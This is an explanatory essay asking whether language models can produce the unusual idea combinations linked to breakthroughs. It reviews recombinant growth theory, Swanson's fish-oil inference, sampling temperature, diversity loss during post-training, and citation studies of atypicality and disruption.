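# Can language models produce the unusual combinations of ideas that lead to breakthroughs?

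## How new ideas come from old ones, and what a language model learns from text

Recombination means making a new idea by joining existing ones. Economists who study invention often treat it as the usual way new ideas arise, and studies of millions of scientific papers link high citation counts to work that adds a few unusual combinations to mostly conventional ones. A language model is a program trained to predict text. Because it learns from what people have already written, it may favor the combinations people usually make and miss the rare ones.

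Whether that suspicion is worrying depends on whether unusual combinations matter in human science, whether models produce them, and whether the answer carries over to alignment research. On the second question, one comparison covers human and machine ideas drawn from the same 11,683 papers. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Its problems include catching a model that behaves well only during tests, and supervising a model whose work people can no longer check. If models take over part of this research, a tendency toward conventional ideas would affect which safety methods anyone tries.

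### Invention as recombination

The economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation as carrying out "new combinations" in *The Theory of Economic Development*, which appeared in English in 1934. He used the phrase broadly to include new goods and new methods of producing existing ones.

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a mathematical model of economic growth on the same thought. In the model, new ideas come from reconfiguring old ones, much as an agricultural research station gets new plant varieties by crossing the ones it has. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through the arithmetic. A stock of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs. If only 1% of pairs are viable and the rest are things like "chicken ice cream", testing every pair yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas give 11,026 pairs, and testing the 6,076 new pairs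 yields another 61 ideas.

The number of possible ideas grows modestly for a few rounds and then very quickly. By the fifth round there are 1.6 million to investigate, and by the sixth 153 million. If each test costs $1 million, the entire output of the US economy in 2020 would pay for about 21 million tests. From the sixth round on, more candidate ideas don't speed up progress, because there isn't enough money to test the ones already waiting. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form.

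That conclusion suggests a machine is unlikely to help much just by proposing more combinations, because there are already too many and few good ways to choose among them. Citation data give some indication of which combinations are good. *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2022) summarises the study of 17.9 million papers as finding that a mix of typical and atypical references best predicted high citation. A pairing of references is atypical if it occurs less often than chance would predict.

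Creativity may also involve more than recombination. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity: combinatorial, which joins existing concepts; exploratory, which searches within an established space of ideas; and transformational, which changes the space itself. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) applied this scheme to methods for generating research ideas with language models, and judged that these methods mostly stay at the combinatorial or exploratory level. Models should therefore do comparatively well at recombination. Failure at it would count heavily against them, but success wouldn't show whether they are capable of transformational creativity.

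### A result hidden in two literatures

Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, gave the best-known demonstration that old publications can contain a new result. In 1986 he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. He got the idea by combining two sets of published findings whose readers did not overlap, without running an experiment. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge", which *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) explains as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in separate fields are unaware of one another.

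Swanson's reasoning linked fish oil (A) to Raynaud's syndrome (C) through certain properties of the blood (B). *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, recounts that Swanson worked backwards from C. A search on Raynaud's turned up a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and red cells that deformed less easily than normal, which suggested blood factors as a possible B. Swanson then searched the literature on blood factors for articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil lowers blood viscosity and makes red cells more deformable. These effects are the opposite of the changes seen in Raynaud's patients. Both findings were in print, but no one had published the inference that fish oil might relieve the syndrome.

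A clinical trial followed in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989). The researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive-oil placebo, then exposed them to water baths as cold as 10 °C and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs on its own, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease did not benefit.

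The trial was small, with borderline statistics (p-values of 0.04 and 0.05), and it led to little further medical research. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on the link fifteen years later and found only five. Three were about text mining, including Swanson's own, one was the 1989 trial, and the last found no significant effect in patients who had Raynaud's as part of a different disorder. The episode is decent evidence that a literature can contain an unnoticed hypothesis that is at least partly right, but much weaker evidence that fish oil is a good treatment.

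Wren also tested how easily a computer could have found the link by brute force. He built a network from 12.9 million records in the medical database MEDLINE, connecting any two genes, drugs, diseases or other objects that appeared in the same record. Then he ranked everything that shared connections with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections, and 1,512th by a more refined measure of how informative the connections were. A few terms, such as "blood", connect to almost everything, so nearly any two objects in medicine are two steps apart. This makes A-B-C chains very easy to produce. Swanson's contribution was to see that this one was worth a trial, which is a small example of Weitzman's bottleneck.

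A language model trained on both literatures would have had both halves of the argument in its training data, while few specialists in either field had encountered both. Whether it would ever combine them in an answer depends on the probabilities it learned and how people sample from them.

### What training on text gives a model

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training the passage comes from a real document, so the true next token is known, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. Specifically, it minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token.

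Training on this penalty pushes the model toward the actual frequencies of tokens, including rare ones. Suppose that after a certain passage writers continue with one token 90% of the time and with another 10% of the time. A model that gives all its probability to the common token does badly, because the rare token comes next one time in ten and −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. The model that assigns exactly 0.9 and 0.1 gets the lowest average penalty.

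To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, meaning here that for every possible passage, its probabilities match how often writers continue the passage with each token. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so this model's probabilities for whole documents are right too. If 1 in 200 research proposals on some topic connect it to a distant field, then 1 in 200 of the model's proposals on that topic would too.

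A text predictor learns how likely each continuation is, not just which one is most likely. The common argument that it must produce predictable ideas overlooks this and is mistaken as it stands. If a model produces unusual combinations less often than they appear in its training text, something other than the goal of prediction has to explain the gap.

The argument concerns only how often unusual combinations appear, not whether they are any good. Matching published work is also a modest benchmark, because most of that work is conventional, and a model that matched it faithfully would write mostly conventional proposals. No real model is perfectly calibrated, either, and rare pairings are where it has the fewest examples to learn from. It could just as easily assign too much probability to nonsense as too little to a good idea.

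### Where a skew could come from

The simplest candidate is a setting called temperature, written T, which controls how the sampling program uses the model's probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. If two options have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, setting T = 0.5 squares them, because the exponent is then 2. The squares are 0.81 and 0.01, which sum to 0.82. Dividing each by that sum gives about 0.988 and 0.012, so the less likely option now appears about one time in 82 instead of one time in ten.

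An unusual combination usually depends on more than one token, so the effect compounds. If it requires three such choices in a row, each with probability 0.1, it appears once in 1,000 attempts at temperature 1 and about once in 551,000 at temperature 0.5. A related setting, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a set total probability. With a cut-off of 0.9, the rarer option in the example would never appear.

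These settings are common. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, note that most of the interfaces through which programmers use models default to lower temperatures or to nucleus sampling. But low temperature cannot be the whole explanation, because they ran their own test at temperature 1 and still found little variety. They drew ten answers to each prompt from 20 models and used a classifier to group answers that would be interchangeable for a user. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave on average 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. On the prompts that the researchers also answered by hand, their own eight answers varied more than those of most models. (Variety alone is cheap, it should be said. The tiny Llama 3.2-1B managed 6.74 different answers, yet scored below GPT-4o once quality counted too.)

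Another candidate is post-training, which turns a text predictor, called the base model, into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of answers that a judge preferred and lowers that of the rejected ones, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. At this point training no longer aims to match the frequencies of ordinary text, so the calibration argument no longer gives a reason to expect rare options to keep their probability.

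In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how post-training affects the diversity of a model's answers. They used Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released a copy from every stage of training, and drew 16 answers per prompt from each copy on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. To measure diversity of meaning, they converted each answer into a vector that represents its content and averaged the distances between the vectors. The finished reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the finished model that answers directly kept 34%. The effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

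The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in stories. An AI judge preferred each finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The reasoning model's wording became more varied while its content became less varied, so someone skimming the outputs could easily miss the loss.

Some of the narrowing is harmless because the model is losing wrong answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost diversity on one coding test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. Training on preferred answers is also only part of the cause. The reasoning model lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning, when it imitated answers from only two other models, and only 4% during preference optimisation. Versions that skipped both stages and went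 straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the diversity on average, but they solved only 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the reasoning model.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every copy at temperature 0.6, so these figures probably include a small effect of temperature. The direction still looks solid. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that, on two sets of prompts, diversity fell at each successive stage of post-training, using a measure that does not rely on comparing vectors.

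The evidence that all models now produce similar ideas is weaker. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, and different models often gave similar answers too. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same prompt score as similar on this scale even when their ideas differ, with 20 to 32% of such pairs above 0.8. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. We don't know how it compares with the similarity among people's answers, because nobody collected human answers to the same prompts.

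Schaeffer and colleagues also reran the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. The other comparisons included a pickpocket, a glacier, a calligrapher and 23 more that each appeared in fewer than seven answers. The models still produced rare metaphors, and changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity.

The last possible cause is the wording of the prompt. A request for the single best idea would skew even a perfectly calibrated model, because its probabilities would match the text that follows such requests, and people who name a single best idea tend to name a favourite. Asking again in a fresh conversation draws from the same narrow set, but Zhang and colleagues got more variety by keeping the earlier answers in view and asking for a different one each time. This is easy to try, whereas restoring the diversity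 that post-training removed probably means changing how developers train the model. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off the reasoning model's written reasoning, the lost diversity failed to return on almost every task.

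## The study of 17.9 million papers

The main evidence that unusual combinations are valuable comes from the citation records of human science. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) tested whether papers that cite unusual mixtures of sources attract more citations themselves. They used 17.9 million research articles from 1950 to 2000 in the Web of Science, a database of which papers cite which.

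### From reference lists to z-scores

The researchers treated a paper's reference list as evidence of the ideas that went into it. They took every pair of references in each list and replaced each cited article with the journal it appeared in, using journals as rough labels for areas of knowledge. Then they counted how often each journal pair occurred among all the papers of a given year. The database covers 15,613 journals, which allows about 122 million pairs.

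The study's worked example is a 1980 chemistry paper on the synthesis of five compounds found in cannabis. It cites 11 journal articles, which form 55 pairs. Three of the articles appeared in *Tetrahedron* and two in *Experientia*, so the paper contributes six of the 454 pairs counted for those two journals in 1980.

A raw count like this means little by itself. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* occurred together 469 times that year, a similar count, but papers cite the first journal so heavily that the two should appear together very often by chance.

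To find out how often, the researchers built ten scrambled copies of the entire network of 302 million citations. A program repeatedly picked two citations and swapped their targets, on condition that the two citing papers came from the same year and the two cited papers did too. Every paper therefore keeps its number of references and their ages, and it receives as many citations as before, with the same spread over time. Only the partners are random. In the scrambled copies *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* met 256 times on average, and the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* met 3,147 times. The z-score of a pair puts the comparison on one scale:

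z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

The expected count is the average over the ten copies, and the standard deviation measures how much the count varied among them. *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* have a z-score of 21.55, which makes the pairing conventional, while *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* have a z-score of −17.67, which makes that pairing atypical.

The size of a z-score reflects how clearly a pairing departs from chance, more than how odd it would seem to a scientist. The observed count of 454 is less than twice the expected 256, but the z-score exceeds 21 because the count varies little between scrambled copies (the figures imply a standard deviation of about 9). The pairing of the *New England Journal of Medicine* with *Brain Research* has a z-score of −121, though few people would call medicine and brain research a daring combination.

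### A toy paper

Uzzi and colleagues summarized each paper's z-scores with two numbers. They used the median to describe the paper's typical pairings and the 10th percentile to describe its most unusual ones.

Suppose a paper cites one article from each of five journals, four in chemistry and one in physiology. That makes ten pairs. Let the six pairs within chemistry have z-scores of 60, 95, 110, 120, 150 and 180, and let the four pairs that involve physiology have −18, −4, 12 and 30. In order, the ten scores are:

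−18, −4, 12, 30, 60, 95, 110, 120, 150, 180

The median lies halfway between the fifth and sixth values, at 77.5. The 10th percentile falls between the lowest two, and the usual interpolation puts it at −18 + 0.9 × 14 = −5.4, which is below zero, so the paper has tail novelty. Whether it also has high median conventionality depends on its decade, because the cut-off is the midpoint of the medians of all papers from that decade. The midpoint was 69.0 in the 1980s and 99.5 in the 1990s, so the toy paper would meet the cut-off in the 1980s but not in the 1990s.

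Without the physiology article, six pairs remain and all are conventional. One reference made the difference only because the list is so short. A single outside reference in a list of n appears in 2/n of the pairs, which is 40% for five references and 5% for 40. Suppose that a pair is atypical only when it joins an outside reference to one from the paper's own field. A paper with 40 references then needs three from outside (111 of its 780 pairs) to push the 10th percentile below zero, since two would give only 76 atypical pairs. Tail novelty therefore requires only a small share of outside references, though in a long list that usually means more than one.

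### Hit rates in four groups

By this measure, science is very conventional. Only 3.54% of papers from the 1980s and 2.67% from the 1990s had a median z-score below zero. Even the 10th-percentile z-score, which reflects a paper's more unusual pairings, was above zero for about 59% of papers in both decades.

Uzzi and colleagues then divided the papers of the 1990s into four groups and counted the hits in each. A hit is a paper in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. The last column below multiplies each group's size by its hit rate, a calculation that isn't in their paper.

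| Group | Share of papers | Hit rate | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High conventionality, tail novelty | 6.7% | 9.11% | 12% |
| High conventionality, no tail novelty | 44% | 5.82% | 51% |
| Low conventionality, tail novelty | 26% | 5.33% | 28% |
| Low conventionality, no tail novelty | 23% | 2.05% | 9% |

The published figure gives the group sizes by bar colour, so the match between sizes and groups needs checking. High conventionality means the upper half of papers, and only 6.7% plus 44% comes to about half. The colour key in the supplement shows which of the other two groups has 26% and which has 23%. With this assignment, the average hit rate is 5.03%, as expected when hits are the top 5% of papers.

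Combining high conventionality with tail novelty nearly doubles a paper's chance of becoming a hit, but the combination is so rare that about 88% of hits lack it. Half of all hits are conventional papers with no tail novelty, so a research programme that never produced an atypical pairing could still produce many highly cited papers.

The two groups with tail novelty add up to 32.7% of papers, but the article's text gives 40.7% for the 1990s. If all eight missing percentage points belonged to the favoured mix, it would account for about a quarter of the hits instead of an eighth. Most hits would still come from other papers.

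Tail novelty adds 3.29 percentage points to the hit rate among conventional papers and 3.28 among unconventional ones. High conventionality adds 3.78 points with tail novelty and 3.77 without it. Each helps by almost the same amount whether or not the other is present, although people often describe the result as if conventional and unusual material reinforced each other. So a researcher or a model that gave up atypical pairings would lose about three hits per 100 papers at either level of conventionality.

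A finer analysis divided papers with at least ten references by 11 levels of conventionality and three sizes of author team, and allowed for differences between fields. In all 33 subsets, papers with tail novelty were more likely to be hits. Hits were most common between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality and rarer above that. The most successful papers were therefore mostly conventional, more so than most other papers, but included some unusual combinations.

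Papers with three or more authors are 37.7% more likely than single-author papers to show tail novelty (49.7% versus 36.1%), though their median z-scores hardly differ. Uzzi and colleagues connect this with the "burden of knowledge", the idea that as science grows, each person masters a smaller part of it, whereas a team can pool several parts. If language models propose few atypical pairings, narrow knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

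### Does the pattern hold up?

The basic result holds in two other databases. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, repeated the analysis on almost 38 million papers from the Microsoft Academic Graph. For the 1990s they found nearly identical group sizes, and the favoured mix again had the highest hit rate. The rate was lower, at 7.85% instead of 9.11%, which is closer to one and a half times the average than to twice. It fell from 9.08% for papers of the 1960s to 7.37% for those of the 2000s. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) reports the same ranking in OpenAlex.

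The claim that the pattern is nearly universal is harder to defend. In the original study, the favoured mix had the highest hit rate in 64.4% of 243 fields, so another mix came first in more than a third. Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), in *Co-citations in context*, traced part of the problem to the scrambling, which ignores disciplines. It can swap a reference in a physics paper with one in an entomology paper as easily as with one in another physics paper. In their data, a set of applied physics papers contained one reference to genetics before the scrambling and 1,496 afterwards. Compared with references scrambled this way, ordinary pairings within a field will look more conventional than they would to anyone working in it.

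Bradley and colleagues therefore scrambled citations only within a field. This roughly halved the mismatch between simulated and real journal pairings and changed the ranking. Among papers from 1995, with hits redefined as the top 1%, conventional papers without tail novelty had the highest hit rate in immunology and in metabolism research. In applied physics, papers with tail novelty and low conventionality had the highest rate. When the researchers ran their method on the whole Web of Science, papers that combined high conventionality with tail novelty again had the highest hit rate.

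Neither background is right for every purpose. Scrambling within immunology identifies pairings that are unusual for immunologists. Scrambling everything identifies those that are unusual in science at large, and is more likely to pick up ideas borrowed from another field. The three fields are also a small sample, and the ranking in applied physics changed from one year to another. But the objection seriously weakens any advice that researchers in every field should aim for the same mix.

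Measuring combinations by journal also causes problems. A 2014 study by Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans, which Bradley and colleagues summarise, found that three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations. When a physicist cites a physics article from such a journal, the pairing can count as atypical even though the ideas aren't an unusual combination. According to *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025), Fontana and colleagues found in 2020 that the score overlaps with interdisciplinarity. The overlap is only partial, since Uzzi and colleagues found that just 40.1% of journal pairs that cross fields have z-scores below zero.

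The link between novelty and citations would still be a correlation even if novelty were measured perfectly. The original analyses control for field, team size and the number of references, but not for talent, money or the quality of the work. Able researchers may both read widely and write good papers, in which case the unusual references would not be what makes the papers good. Audience size could also explain the link, because a paper with a conventional core is relevant to a large established field, and an element from a second field may bring in readers there. Citations could then rise even if the idea were no better. Citations also measure attention, and some results based on the disruption index, which scores how far later papers cite a work instead of the work it built on, conflict with this one.

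### Novel papers pay off late and unevenly

Eight years of citations may also be too short a record. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 papers published in 2001 for 15 years. They used a stricter definition of novelty, under which a paper has to cite two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. A paper's score is the sum of 1 − s over its new pairs, where s is the cosine similarity between the two journals' co-citation records. This similarity is near 1 if papers tend to cite both journals alongside the same other journals, and 0 if there is no overlap. Only 11% of papers had any new pairs, and the researchers called the top-scoring 1% in each field highly novel.

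One of these highly novel papers explained how valproic acid, an established drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells. The researchers connected existing knowledge of the drug with separate findings that an enzyme, histone deacetylase, suppresses gene activity. They guessed that the drug blocks the enzyme, and confirmed this in experiments. The paper cites 42 journals, which form 861 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. Swanson reasoned similarly about fish oil, but he had no laboratory to test his idea. Many later studies tested valproic acid against cancer.

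Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of ranking in the top 1% of their field by citations than similar papers with no new pairs. Their chance of doing so was about 1.6%, compared with about 1.0% for the other papers. They also had 15% higher odds of ranking in the bottom tenth rather than the middle.

Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1% when judged on fewer than three years of citations, and their advantage appeared only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers, those with at least one new pair but a novelty score below the top 1%, needed nine years. The eight-year limit that Uzzi and colleagues used may therefore understate the value of some unusual work. Highly novel papers also had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited in other fields, but no significant advantage in their own. Wang and colleagues thus found that novel papers did worst early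 on and within their own field, which is when and where reviewers and funders usually judge an idea.

Their measure relies partly on hindsight. To exclude trivial combinations, they counted a new pair only if another paper used it again within three years. This rule also excludes new combinations that nobody followed up, which probably makes novelty look less risky than it is.

Expert opinion gives both journal-based scores mixed support. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references* (2019) compares them with the labels that specialists attach to papers on F1000Prime, a recommendation service. The comparison supports the score of Uzzi and colleagues but casts doubt on that of Wang and colleagues. In *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026), however, the Uzzi score matches experts' novelty labels less well than a measure based on the papers' text.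 This suggests that measures of novelty should consider what papers are about as well as which journals they cite.

### Surprising ideas and surprising sources

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, measured surprise in a paper's content, described by its subject keywords, separately from surprise in its context, described by the journals it cites. They trained a statistical model on past papers to predict which whole combinations would appear the following year, instead of comparing pairs with a scrambled network. A combination's surprise is its improbability under that model. The data included 19.9 million biomedical papers, about 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents.

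The model gives each combination an expected frequency λ:

λ = (Σ_d Π_i θ_id) × Π_i r_i

Here θ_id is the probability that item i (a keyword or a journal) belongs to a hidden topic d, and r_i reflects how popular the item is. The part in brackets is large when all the items probably belong to the same topic. For example, if there are two topics and four journals, each with probability 0.9 of belonging to the first topic, the bracket is 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or about 0.656. Replacing one journal with another whose probability for the first topic is 0.01 reduces the bracket to about 0.008, roughly an 80th of its former value.

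One distant source among familiar ones is thus enough to make a paper very surprising on this measure, so a paper can easily be both very surprising and conventional at its core. Shi and Evans's finding that the chance of a hit keeps rising with surprise is therefore compatible with Uzzi and colleagues' finding that it is highest for papers with a very conventional core.

Shi and Evans counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 10% by citations among papers of the same year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising content were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising context were about four times as likely. Papers that were most surprising in both were about five times as likely, and nearly half of them were hits.

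Surprising content and surprising context were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0 and 0.03. A paper by Altschul and colleagues on a program for searching protein and DNA databases, one of the 15 most cited articles of all time, is at the 97th percentile for surprising context but only the 15th for surprising content. Nobel Prize-winning papers in medicine have surprising content but less surprising context than average. A score built from journals, like that of Uzzi and colleagues, could therefore rate many of them as ordinary. This is the strongest reason not to treat journal pairs as a substitute for ideas. When a language model proposes a project, the keywords are probably a better guide to its ideas than the bibliography.

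Shi and Evans found that surprising work was most clearly linked to "expeditions", in which scientists take an approach from their own field to a problem in a distant one and publish for the audience there. In biomedicine, the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to produce a hit. Mixed teams and varied careers were also linked to more hits, but less strongly.

Like a language model, their model learns from past work to predict what comes next. The published papers it rated least likely were the ones most often highly cited, and sampling only the likeliest continuations from a language model would tend to miss ideas of that kind. But improbability is a poor guide by itself. Given one real combination of biomedical keywords and one random combination, the model rated the real one more likely 98% of the time, so random combinations are improbable too, and most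 of them are presumably useless. The link between surprise and citations holds among papers that someone thought worth writing and that reviewers accepted, and Shi and Evans had no rejected papers to compare them with. Raising a language model's temperature would produce more improbable combinations, but it would not select among them as researchers and reviewers do.

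## Whether unusual combinations overturn ideas or only attract citations

A paper can be highly cited for extending an accepted theory or for overturning it, and citation counts don't distinguish between the two. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) argue in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* that breakthroughs come from replacing dominant ideas, while unusual combinations mostly extend existing ones. If they are right, the link between unusual combinations and citations is weak evidence that such combinations lead to breakthroughs, and avoiding them might not much reduce a language model's chance of producing one.

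### A score for replacing earlier work

Their evidence depends on the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith devised for patents in 2017. It looks at what later papers cite alongside the paper in question:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and Nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The score is 1 if all of these later papers fall in the first group and −1 if they all fall in the second.

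Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper. Of these, 50 cite none of its references and 10 cite at least one. Another 40 papers cite the references but not the paper. The score is (50 − 10)/100, or 0.4. If the references were famous, and 1,940 papers rather than 40 cited them without citing the paper, the score would drop to 40/2,000, or 0.02, even though the same 60 papers cited it in the same way. Most real scores are close to zero for this reason, and the top 5% begins at about 0.02.

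Li and colleagues illustrate the index with two genetics papers. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix scores 0.96, because later authors cite it without also citing its sources. The 2001 draft of the human genome scores −0.005, which puts it in the bottom 13%. Both were major achievements, but the genome draft added to existing knowledge without overturning it.

### Why a combination might replace nothing

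Li and colleagues argue that a new idea must do the same job as an old one, and do it better, to displace it. They call this functional equivalence. A combination of distant ideas usually does a different job from any of its parts. Their example is a microwave oven with a built-in television, which would be novel but would replace neither appliance.

Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers helped found computer science, yet a score based on unusual journal pairs rates it as conventional. Its seven references are all to mainstream mathematics and logic, including work by Gödel, Church, Kleene and Hilbert, whom any young logician of the time would have cited. Turing took up a problem they were already working on and recast it in terms of a machine following simple steps.

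The displacement view of progress, which owes much to Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, holds that researchers make breakthroughs by studying a dominant idea closely enough to find where it fails, and that searching widely is no substitute. The view is plausible, but the same paper can be both an unusual combination and a replacement, because a method borrowed from a distant field can do an old job better. How often this happens is an empirical question.

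### Forty-one million papers

Li and colleagues analyzed 41 million journal articles published between 1965 and 2024 from OpenAlex, a public database of scientific papers. They measured atypicality by the 10th-percentile z-score with its sign reversed, so a score above zero means tail novelty. In every broad discipline, period and team size they examined, average disruption fell as atypicality rose. With this many papers, almost any slope would be statistically significant, so the consistency across these groups is stronger evidence than the p-values.

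Such a correlation could reflect two types of scientist, one who reads widely and one who attacks established theories. To rule this out, the researchers compared 3,382 papers with their own earlier versions, usually a preprint followed by a journal article about two and a half years later. Each version had its own citations. Papers whose references became more atypical in revision tended to become less disruptive, with a slope of −0.0009. A rise of ten points in atypicality went with a fall of about 0.009 in disruption, which is not trivial on a scale where 0.02 is a high score.

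The comparison holds the authors and the topic constant, but not the length of the reference list. One of the papers, on share prices, went from 18 references to 33. Longer lists automatically lower the disruption score, because later papers have more chances to cite something on them. In the example above, suppose the idea and people's use of it stay the same, but the published version adds one popular reference that 15 of the 50 independent citers also cite. Nᵢ falls to 35, Nⱼ rises to 25, and the score drops from 0.4 to 0.1, even if no one else cites the new reference.

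The researchers also measured recombination by what they call knowledge span. They labelled each reference with one or more of 292 fields, used language models to estimate how far apart the fields are in meaning, and defined a paper's span as the largest distance between fields in its reference list. Papers with a larger span were again less disruptive, and this held for all three models used to estimate the distances. But adding references can increase the largest distance and never reduce it, so this measure has the same weakness. The checks hold field, period, team size and citation count fixed, but not the number of references. Until a check holds that number fixed too, the negative correlation is best treated as suggestive.

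### Replacement within a topic

If the displacement view is right, disruptive papers should also be about the same topic as the work they replace. Li and colleagues took each paper's most-cited reference to represent the dominant idea behind it. Among 49,077 highly disruptive papers with more than 100 citations, 52% shared a field label with that reference, compared with 1.4% expected if labels were assigned at random. Random assignment is a weak baseline, however, because nearly all papers cite work in their own field.

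A better test compared the text of abstracts. Similarity between a paper and its most-cited reference was high for papers that strongly developed earlier work, lowest for those with disruption near zero, and higher again for the most disruptive ones. The displacement view predicts this rise at the disruptive end, and the rise remained after adjustments for field, citation counts and the years between the two papers. Its size is less certain. In the June version of the study, similarity rose by about 5 percentile points from the least to the most disruptive of the disruptive papers, after all adjustments. In the December version, *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), it rose by 29 points over the same range.

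In an example from the December version, a 1972 paper on identifying chemicals in lichens improved a procedure published in 1970, and later researchers cited the improved procedure without the original. The 1972 paper's disruption score of 0.31 puts it in the top 1% of all papers, though nobody would call it a scientific revolution. The index measures whether a paper replaced earlier work, not whether that work was important.

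### Ten landmark papers

To check the index on clearly important papers, the researchers used interviews from 2019 in which twenty scientists at ten institutions in five countries had nominated 190 papers as either disruptive or developmental. The disruptive papers averaged 0.21 on the index and the developmental ones −0.011. The index would score the disruptive paper higher in 83% of pairs with one paper of each kind, so it captures a distinction that scientists recognise.

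The ten most frequently nominated disruptive papers became the study's landmark breakthroughs. Nine of them have both scores, which the December version lists:

| Paper | Citations | Citations of its most-cited reference | Disruption | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and Crick, DNA (1953) | 6,311 | 118 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Mandelbrot, coastlines (1967) | 2,419 | 88 | 0.95 | −4.68 |
| Lorenz, chaos (1963) | 12,213 | 1,407 | 0.81 | 2.27 |
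| Turing, computation (1936) | 2,700 | 229 | 0.71 | −13.75 |
| Watts and Strogatz, networks (1998) | 23,626 | 4,934 | 0.53 | 46.09 |
| Blei and colleagues, text modelling (2003) | 10,340 | 1,027 | 0.42 | −24.37 |
| Wynn, infant arithmetic (1992) | 815 | 406 | 0.36 | −3.12 |
| Kirkpatrick and colleagues, optimisation (1983) | 24,395 | 24,156 | 0.29 | 17.36 |
| Nash, game theory (1951) | 3,491 | 2,173 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

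The tenth is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It mainly cites conference papers, which the journal-based score doesn't handle.

Li and colleagues conclude that disruption identifies breakthroughs better than atypicality does. Their method almost guaranteed this result, because they asked scientists to name disruptive papers and defined the term for them. If they had asked for the most fruitful syntheses, they would have received a different list.

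The atypicality column is more informative, and it doesn't support the displacement view. Five of the nine papers score above zero. The December version adds nine landmarks chosen by the editors of *Nature*, including the DNA paper, which was already among the first nine. Eight of the 17 distinct papers have tail novelty. Across the database, the share with tail novelty rose from nearly 20% in 1965 to over 50% in 2020, and most of the landmarks date from before 2000. So unusual references look about as common among these breakthroughs as in other papers, or somewhat more common. Watts and Strogatz's paper is in the top 1% for both atypicality and disruption, which would be surprising if the two were at odds.

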